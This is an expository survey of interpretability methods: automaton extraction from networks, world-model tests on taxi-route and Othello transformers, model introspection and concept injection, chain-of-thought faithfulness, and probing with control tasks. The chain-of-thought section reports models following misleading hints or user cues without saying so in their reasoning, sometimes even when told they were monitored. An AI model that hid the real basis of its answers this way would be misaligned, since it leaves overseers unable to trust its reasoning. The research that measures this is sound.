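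Suppose a network accepts strings of 0s and 1s if the number of 1s is a multiple of three. L* keeps a table of histories and continuations:

| History | With nothing added | With "1" added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Reject |
| 1 | Reject | Reject |
| 11 | Reject | Accept |

At first the table has only the middle column, where "1" and "11" have the same entry. The algorithm therefore proposes a two-state automaton, which rejects "111". The network accepts that string, so it is a counterexample. The algorithm then adds the last column, which separates "1" from "11" and gives the automaton its third state.

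Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to recurrent networks trained to accept or reject strings. Membership queries were easy because they could run the network on any string. Equivalence queries were harder because checking whether L*'s proposed automaton matched the network would mean testing infinitely many strings. Instead, they divided the network's possible activations into regions, built a rough second automaton from the regions and looked for strings that the two automata classified differently. Running the network on such a string showed which automaton was wrong. This step requires access to activations, so it isn't purely behavioural.

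Testing random strings can also answer equivalence queries approximately, without access to activations. On two networks trained to recognise balanced brackets with letters in between, this worked much less well than using activations. The automata found with random strings within 400 seconds handled nesting only to depths of 2 and 3, and agreed with their networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings. The automata found using activations reached depth 8 and agreed on 99.98%. Each counterexample typically added one more level of nesting to the automaton, as the Myhill-Nerode theorem would suggest.

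The search also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, L* found that it wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no such errors. But Weiss and colleagues couldn't extract a usable automaton from this network. The last complete proposal had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training strings. They suspect the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton.

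### Using probabilities instead of yes and no

A language model gives probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting strings, so Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) adapted L* in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*. Each entry in its table is the probability of the last token of a continuation, given everything before it. They avoided the probabilities of whole strings because these are close to zero for all long strings, which would make very different histories look alike.

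Two histories match if all their entries differ by no more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1. Two histories can therefore both match a third without matching each other. For example, if a token's probability is 0.50 after one history, 0.58 after a second and 0.66 after a third, the second matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match. The algorithm therefore splits the groups until every pair within a group matches. To look for counterexamples, it draws up to 500 samples from the network and the automaton and compares their probabilities at every step.

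The method needs token probabilities after any prefix the algorithm chooses, but not activations. With a service that returns only text, it would need many more queries because it would have to estimate each probability by sampling. Estimating one probability near 0.5 to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 samples, and the table may have thousands of entries.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on three small artificial languages in which the next token can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. They compared it with Alergia and with n-gram models, which predict the next token from at most the previous five tokens. Both used 500,000 samples from the network. The percentages show how often each model's most likely next token differed from the network's.

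| States in the true automaton | Probabilistic L* | Alergia | Best n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 states, 0.0% | 56 states, 0.4% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 5 states, 0.0% | 25 states, 2.3% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 4 states, 0.0% | 47 states, 2.0% | 18.9% |

Probabilistic L* recovered the structure of all three automata. Alergia's automata predicted nearly as well but had five to twelve times as many states, so an extracted automaton can predict accurately without having the right structure.

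The tolerance can also be too loose. On a dataset with 20 symbols and t = 0.1, the algorithm accepted an automaton with a single state, and therefore no memory. The automaton's top prediction differed from the network's 38% of the time. Halving the tolerance and including rare continuations produced an automaton with 152 states and reduced the disagreement to 9%.

The method also works on transformers, but Weiss and colleagues point out that the analogy with an automaton is weaker there. A transformer has no running state like a recurrent network's, so an automaton extracted from it may not resemble anything inside the transformer.

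### Why a legal next move is weak evidence

If the true rules are known, a researcher can skip the extraction and test the model against them, usually by checking how often the model's most likely next token is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can do very well on this check without having learned the rules.

Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row before then. A move is legal if its column has room. Suppose a model gives each column a probability of 1/7 at every turn, using no information about the board. If each column holds up to 1,000 disks, the share of possible boards with no full column is (1000/1001)^7, or 99.3%. Every move is legal on those boards, so the model appears more than 99% correct.

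Longer continuations reveal the problem. If the first column has room for ten disks on one board and three on another, playing there four times in a row is legal only on the first board, but no shorter run in that column distinguishes the two. The Myhill-Nerode boundary is Vafa and colleagues' term for the set of shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. In one of their examples, the shortest such continuation has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards and so don't distinguish them.

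They built two tests from this idea. Both count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, normally 0.01.

The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, samples 30 continuations after the first, and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects even one of them.

The distinction test takes histories that lead to two different states, and has two scores:

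recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B|

precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|

B is the true boundary, and Bₘ is the boundary implied by the model's probabilities. D contains every continuation that is legal only after the first history, and Dₘ contains every continuation that the model accepts only after the first history. Recall therefore measures the share of real differences between two states that the model reflects, and precision measures the share of the model's differences that are real. The model that guesses columns at random has a recall of 0 because it accepts every continuation after every history.

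### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they trained on directions for taxi rides. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes under simulated traffic and one on random walks through the city. The best models had 89.3 million parameters for the shortest routes and 1.5 billion for the other two datasets.

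All three models produced legal routes for 96% to 99% of origin-destination pairs that were absent from their training data. The model trained on shortest routes generated the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A probe of the last layer's activations also identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

| Training data | Legal next turn | Intersection read from activations | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
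|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The low recall in the first two rows is partly expected. A model that had learned the map perfectly but wrote only shortest routes would give very little probability to legal turns off the shortest route, and the test would count those turns as missed. The compression scores are harder to reconcile with a correctly learned map. The shortest route from an intersection to a destination is the same however the driver reached the intersection, so a model that had learned the map should continue the same way after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. The model trained on shortest routes did so for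 only about a tenth of the states tested.

The model trained on random walks scored 0.50 for compression, but 1.00 when tested only one turn ahead. The test is strict, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the model's map was wrong. Thirty continuations of 40 turns give 1,200 chances to fail. If each had a 0.1% chance of an accidental mismatch, about 70% of pairs would fail. Vafa and colleagues report that changing the number of sampled continuations made little difference to the scores.

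They also drew the map that each model's routes implied. The drawing program started with the real intersections and no streets, then followed 6,400 generated routes between random pairs of intersections. Where a turn was legal, it added the real street. Where a turn was impossible, it added a new street from that intersection. It limited the length of the new streets and the number of streets leaving each intersection, and it chose the endpoint that kept the rest of the route legal for longest. Even with this help, the map for the random-walk model had streets that pointed the wrong way for their labels and streets that would have to pass above others.

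About 20% of the random-walk model's routes between these random pairs were invalid, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether scattered mistakes could explain the bad map. They took correct routes, changed one direction at random in the same share of them and ran the program again. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, which rules out isolated mistakes as the explanation. But a model that had learned the right streets could still represent its position incorrectly, and then several turns in a row would fit the wrong intersection. The probe's 99% accuracy makes this less likely, at least on ordinary routes. The reconstructed maps also depend on the program, which forces all the routes onto a single map, and the model may not have had a fixed map of any kind.

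### Detours

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models could recover from a wrong turn, as a driver who knows the city can. They had the models generate routes and, with a fixed probability at each turn, replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that stayed legal and reached the destination.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
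|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In the 1% column, a single detour was usually enough to make the first model fail. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, judging from the total number of tokens, and a route of that length has a 68% chance of having no detour at all. The model completed 69% of routes.

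The random-walk model still completed about half of its routes when the researchers replaced 75% of the turns with the legal turn it had rated least likely, even though it had failed half of the compression tests and its implied map was badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues argue that an incoherent map makes a model fragile. The two models trained on shortest routes support this, but the random-walk model shows that a model can be quite robust without passing the compression test. Its training data included many odd routes, so detours took it less far from that data than they took the other two models from theirs.

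### Othello and logic puzzles

Training data made an even larger difference in Othello, a board game in which players place disks on an 8-by-8 board. Vafa and colleagues tested two transformers from an earlier study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two models performed about equally well at predicting legal next moves and on tests with activation probes.

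| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours at 10% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The 0.98 helps in judging the taxi results because it shows that a trained transformer can pass even the strict compression test. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games probably cover a much narrower range of positions. A model trained on them can predict legal moves in similar games without learning which openings lead to the same board.

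To test large language models, Vafa and colleagues used a puzzle about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as that one person is in seat 1, rules out some seating arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. Different statements can leave the same set, and then exactly the same further statements are possible. The researchers couldn't get token probabilities from all the models, so they asked the models whether a further statement was possible and let them reason in writing before answering.

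The eight models were current in 2024 and are now well behind newer ones. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined all the seats, but it scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Compression scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama-2 70B to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B, and no model scored above 0.57 on distinction recall. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a model can solve such puzzles without a coherent model of the situation.

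Random errors could account for some of these low scores. For each state, the compression test compared a model's two answers on each of up to five further statements, and one disagreement meant failure. Suppose a model has learned how the puzzle works but answers each question wrong with an independent probability of 10%. Its two answers about the same statement would agree 82% of the time, and all five pairs would agree only 37% of the time (0.82⁵), giving a score of 0.37. GPT-4's score of 0.21 would require an error rate of about 16%, which is high for a model that solved every complete puzzle, although judging whether a statement is possible may be harder. Sending the same prompt twice would show how often the answers differ by chance.

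### From small languages to English

These methods work best with small sets of symbols. A state in the Manhattan test combines the current intersection with the destination, so the true automaton has about 21 million states. Drawing 400 samples for each state would take more than 8 billion in total. Vafa and colleagues avoided this by testing randomly chosen pairs of states, which was possible only because they already had the correct map. No one has a complete set of rules for English to use in the same way.

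Extraction without known rules has worked poorly even with vocabularies far smaller than that of English. Weiss and colleagues studied networks in 2019 that used at most 60 symbols, while a current language model may have more than 100,000 tokens. On the six harder datasets, drawn from fields such as language, software and biology, simple n-gram tables imitated the networks better than probabilistic L* did. For one dataset with 33 symbols, the best table disagreed with the network on 9.9% of predictions, while the automaton that L* produced disagreed on 30.1%. But the table had 186,601 entries, which made it of little use as an explanation.

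Ordinary text also has too many distinctions for the exact definition of equivalence, which would give almost every history its own state. If a story mentions a dog called Biscuit, the name may come up again 500 words later, so that history has different likely continuations from one in which the dog is called Rex. Allowing small differences in next-token probabilities would merge the two histories, because the name rarely affects the next word, but the automaton would then lose the dog's name.

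Reconstructing only the distinctions that bear on one question is more practical. To study agreement, a researcher could replace every word with a label such as "singular noun" or "plural verb". *PrefixGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models that carry out multi-step tasks as agents. It turns each run into a sequence of events, builds a prefix tree and adapts Alergia to compare how often runs fail soon after each prefix. Two prefixes can share a state only if their failure rates are similar and remain similar after the same next events. The resulting automaton can help diagnose where runs go wrong, even though it leaves out most of what the model wrote. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) relies on another kind of simplicity, the low-rank structure of a model's logits.

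## Judging what a model says about itself

Asking a language model what it has learned takes one query, far fewer than the thousands needed to extract an automaton from it. The answer is a self-report, generated text in which a model describes its own knowledge, behaviour or internal state. Models easily produce such text whether or not it is true. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The last of the six steps it described included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. It could have produced this description just by imitating the many writers' accounts of their work in its training text.

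A self-report can also be true without being evidence about the model's internal workings. A developer may have trained the model to say, correctly, that it is a transformer. The model may also infer something about itself from the text it has just produced, as any other reader could.

### What an observer could work out

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact more reliably than an observer who has the same inputs and outputs. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add that the observer should need no more computation than the model does. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

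Testing whether a model has privileged access to information about itself requires comparing it with a second model or a classifier that sees only the public evidence. Suppose a model predicts with 80% accuracy whether it will answer a quiz question correctly. If a second model that sees only the questions also reaches 80%, the first model's self-report may reflect only which questions are hard. If the second model reaches 65%, the first may have privileged access, or the second may just be worse at this kind of task. Having each model predict both itself and the other helps to separate these explanations.

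### The dispute over temperature

Comșa and Shanahan proposed a looser standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. They argued that a model can meet this standard by correctly reporting its sampling temperature. The temperature affects which words are sampled, and the model can infer from those words whether the setting was high or low. They aimed to clarify a concept, so they gave examples and didn't measure accuracy.

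Song and Lederman's group tested the idea on two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models. They asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence. They repeated this three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature.

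They then asked all four models to judge the temperature behind sentences the models had written at 0.5 or below and at 1.5 or above. A model judging its own temperature did no better than a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence. Neither did better than guessing, so these models couldn't report their temperature at all.

Temperature is an unusual thing to ask a model about, because the program applies it to the logits after the network has computed them, and the network never receives the setting. The network could still have an advantage over an outside observer if it could compare each word drawn with the probability it had assigned to that word, since improbable words are drawn more often at high temperatures. The four models showed no sign of doing this, but that is little evidence about whether models can report facts that their activations do contain.

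### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best evidence for privileged access from outputs alone comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u", without writing "Fuji" first. Running the model on the original prompt shows whether the prediction was right.

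Without training on the task, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of questions about that model. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behaviour (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's (36.6%). GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

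Memorised facts don't easily explain two further results. First, the training gave only each model's most likely answer, but the trained models also learned something about how likely their other answers were. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a task about animals, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. Second, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. Where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

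The ability was narrow. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character of a story they would write, or the tone of a film review. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by internally starting the task and reading a property of the result, which would only work for short replies. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" (76.5% against 74.5%).

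Song and colleagues, in the study of grammar questions described earlier, object that the two models in such a comparison may differ too much. Llama may predict Llama best because GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for it. They therefore compared nearly identical models, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For each pair, they measured how well one model's answers to questions about language matched the other's token probabilities. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The study found no such advantage for grammar or for choosing the next word, and the correlations for grammar never exceeded 0.25, even when a model's answers were compared with its own probabilities.

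These results are compatible, because only Binder's group trained its models to predict themselves. The twins were also fairly small, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The two studies suggest that training can create some privileged access, but give no reason to assume it in a model without such training. A twin trained on the first model's behaviour would be a stricter comparison than GPT-4o was for Llama.

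Models can also learn to describe their own behaviour accurately without being trained to do so, though this may happen well after they learn the behaviour itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly chosen preferences about five features, such as a washing machine's noise and price, and the training text contained only choices. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only about 0.25 with the preferences it reported. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

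Atkinson and colleagues also compared which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing with which parts mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 matched models with inaccurate reports. This is evidence that the accurate reports drew on the same learned preferences as the choices, which the reports alone couldn't show.

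### When a classifier does as well

Some studies have asked models to report on their activations directly. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Success could mean that the model has access to its activations, but it may also be able to infer the labels from the sentences alone.

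*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compared a model's predictions of labels derived from its own activations with the predictions of classifiers that received only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. The classifiers matched or beat the model when the labels were based on the main directions of variation in its activations. Other labels came from an activation probe that separated morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. When Singh and colleagues trained that probe on shuffled labels, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

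They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Models had to rate, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activations favoured "Paris" and, separately, "Rome". Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for "Paris" and 54% for "Rome", while a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, and the classifier 57% and 50%. The classifier may be able to predict the ratings from the words alone because familiar names tend to go with stronger memories.

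A classifier's success doesn't prove that the model used the same clues. A model with some access to its activations might also fail to learn an arbitrary pattern from a few hundred examples. But if an outsider does equally well, the model's answers aren't evidence of privileged access.

### Putting a concept into the activations

A researcher can get around this problem by changing the activations while leaving the prompt alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic did this with Claude models. The method, concept injection, has three steps:

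1. Record the model's activations at one layer after "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and may or may not do so on this trial.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about, while adding a multiple of the vector to its activations.

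A response passed only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named that concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one.

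The vectors didn't make Claude answer yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey also changed the prompt to ask Claude to name any concept it chose if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without reporting an injection. Claude still passed 18% of 50 trials. In some failed trials, the concept affected Claude's wording but not whether it reported an injection. With "ocean" injected, Claude denied detecting anything in one response and then added that the ocean remained calm.

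Even if these rates are accurate, the model's reports would be a poor way to detect tampering. Suppose someone tampers with one run in 100, and the model reports tampering in 20% of the tampered runs and 1% of the others. A false positive rate of 1% is possible because 100 trials without tampering can't rule it out. Only about 17% of the model's reports of tampering would then be correct, and a report of no tampering would lower the chance of tampering only from 1% to 0.8%. However, the two most capable models in the test did best, so newer ones may be more reliable.

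### Detecting a change without identifying it

Naming the concept may be less impressive than detecting the injection, because the injected vector also pushes the model towards writing about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the two abilities separately, using 821 concepts and two large open-weight models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable responses at the most sensitive layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Llama 3.1 405B's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one.

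The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while correct answers came later, after about 43 words at one layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less at the later layers. This is consistent with a model that detects something unusual, guesses a common word, and gets the concept right mainly when the continuing injection pushes the concept's name into its text.

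Some of the detections may also be false. At a setting where injection detection worked well, Qwen also reported in 29% of usable responses that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the question about injection into Qwen itself, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain the whole effect. At many other layers, the model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

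Singh and colleagues tested what caused the remaining detections. They added trials in which, instead of injecting a concept, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these as injections. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore have been detecting anything unusual, whether it came from the prompt or from tampering.

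Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected over its words, so they didn't simply confuse the concept with text. But copying a sentence doesn't require working out why an internal state is unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. They argue that introspection in a strong sense requires an internal representation of the model's own state, beyond the state itself. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large would pass a detection test without such a representation. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't show one directly.

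Work from autumn 2026 hasn't settled the question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained a model to report ordinary internal signals and found that the components involved in detecting anomalies also helped with these reports. This suggests that the mechanism does more than detect tampering, but the paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access without such training. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could control their activations, rather than report them. The task was to raise a score calculated from the model's activations while repeating one sentence for 50 turns. Any effects were small and varied between models and datasets. On one set of sentences, the measured quantity drifted upwards even when the scores were random. A November survey, *Understanding AI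 from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The same control is necessary for separate systems trained to describe a model's activations.

### Written reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before its answer differs from the self-reports above because the model takes it as input while producing the answer, so it can be part of the computation. Readers often treat this reasoning as a report of how the model reached the answer. It is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

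To test faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. The reasoning and the answer differed in whether they acknowledged the hint in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

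Mentioning a hint is also a weaker requirement than admitting to have acted on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's views, such as a political leaning, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They calculate

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

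If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, silent adoption is 20% of all answers. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the cue from raw emails or notes than when they received a plain summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably eliminate the difference.

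The model may sometimes have failed to mention a cue in an email because the cue didn't affect its answer. Each question had two sides, and only about half the answers matched the cued side, so many of the matches could have been coincidental. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but they didn't establish that the cue caused each answer.

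*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? Chain-of-Thought Can Be Faithful without Hint Verbalization* (2025) presents the opposing view. In one example, the reasoning reaches the hinted answer by reinterpreting an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. If the model relies on that bad step, the reasoning shows how it reached the answer but not why the bad step appeared. Finding out what influenced the model still requires running it with and without the hint.

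### A test for any self-report

Suppose a shopping assistant writes, "I usually recommend the cheaper product." The following checks show how much that sentence reveals about the model:

1. **Check the behaviour.** Give it 200 pairs of products that vary in price and quality, in separate conversations, and count its choices. A claim that predicts nothing, such as one about how choosing feels, can't pass this step.
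2. **Ask an outsider.** Give another model the same product descriptions and have it predict the choices. If it also expects the cheaper products, the report may be common sense about shopping assistants.
3. **Change the wording.** Ask again after a conversation about luxury goods. If the report changes but the choices in the 200 separate conversations are the same as before, it was following the text.
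4. **Change the model.** Train a copy to choose expensive products, using examples that never describe the preference, then ask the copy the original question in a new conversation. If it still reports a preference for cheap products, the report doesn't depend on what now drives its choices.
5. **Look for false alarms.** Ask about preferences it doesn't have, such as one for products with short names, and count how often it claims them.

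A report that passes only the first check can still help predict what the assistant will recommend. It is evidence of privileged access only if the model outperforms the outsider, preferably a near-identical model, and still does so after its own behaviour changes. Someone using a closed model through a chat window can carry out every check except the fourth, which requires training the model further.

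## Comparing outputs with probes of hidden activations

A self-report contains only what a model writes when asked. A researcher with access to the model's weights can instead train a probe to predict a property from its hidden activations. If the probe predicts the right answer where the model writes a wrong one, the model may have learned more than its outputs suggest. But the probe may also have learned the answer from its own training, or found information that the model never uses.

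### How to build a probe

To build a probe that detects whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and label each one singular or plural.
2. Run the model on each opening and save the activation at one layer and one token, such as the last word before the verb.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the activation, leaving the model's weights as they are.
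4. Test the classifier on openings that it didn't see in training.
5. Repeat this for other layers, and choose the best layer without looking at the test results.

The most common classifier is a linear probe, which calculates

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b. As a toy case, take an activation of only two numbers, h = (2, 1), with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.5. Then w·h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2, so the exponent is −1.5 and the probability of a plural subject is 0.82.

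The test openings need different nouns from the training ones, since a probe could otherwise pass by memorizing that "keys" goes with "plural". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used a stricter test for probes of logical validity in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* Their examples used 30 argument structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, and they tested every probe on a structure missing from its training data.

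Many probing studies report the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off between yes and no.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A large enough classifier with enough examples can learn almost any labelling of its inputs. If a probe labels words as nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy, the activations may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have used them only to identify each word and then learned the word's usual label.

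Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "dog" draws "adverb", then every "dog" in the data counts as an adverb. The language model can't have learned these tags from its training text, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

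selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo has learned. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe of the same design did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). The usual way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it didn't reliably help.

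Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which would help a probe memorise their tags.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats low selectivity as a sign that researchers can't tell what the probe has used. Low selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the control. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The control rests on the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the activations. But activations usually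 identify the word, and a probe needs nothing else to learn the word's random tag.

The best control for a probe depends on what else the probe could be detecting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

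### When the model doesn't use the information

Even a very selective probe may find information that does not affect the behaviour under study. For example, a probe of the activation just before the verb might detect whether the sentence began with "The" or "Those", but the model may not need that information to choose between "is" and "are" when the noun itself is marked as singular or plural.

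One remedy is to remove the information and see whether the model's output changes. With a linear probe whose weights w have length 1, as in the toy case, the researcher replaces each activation with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

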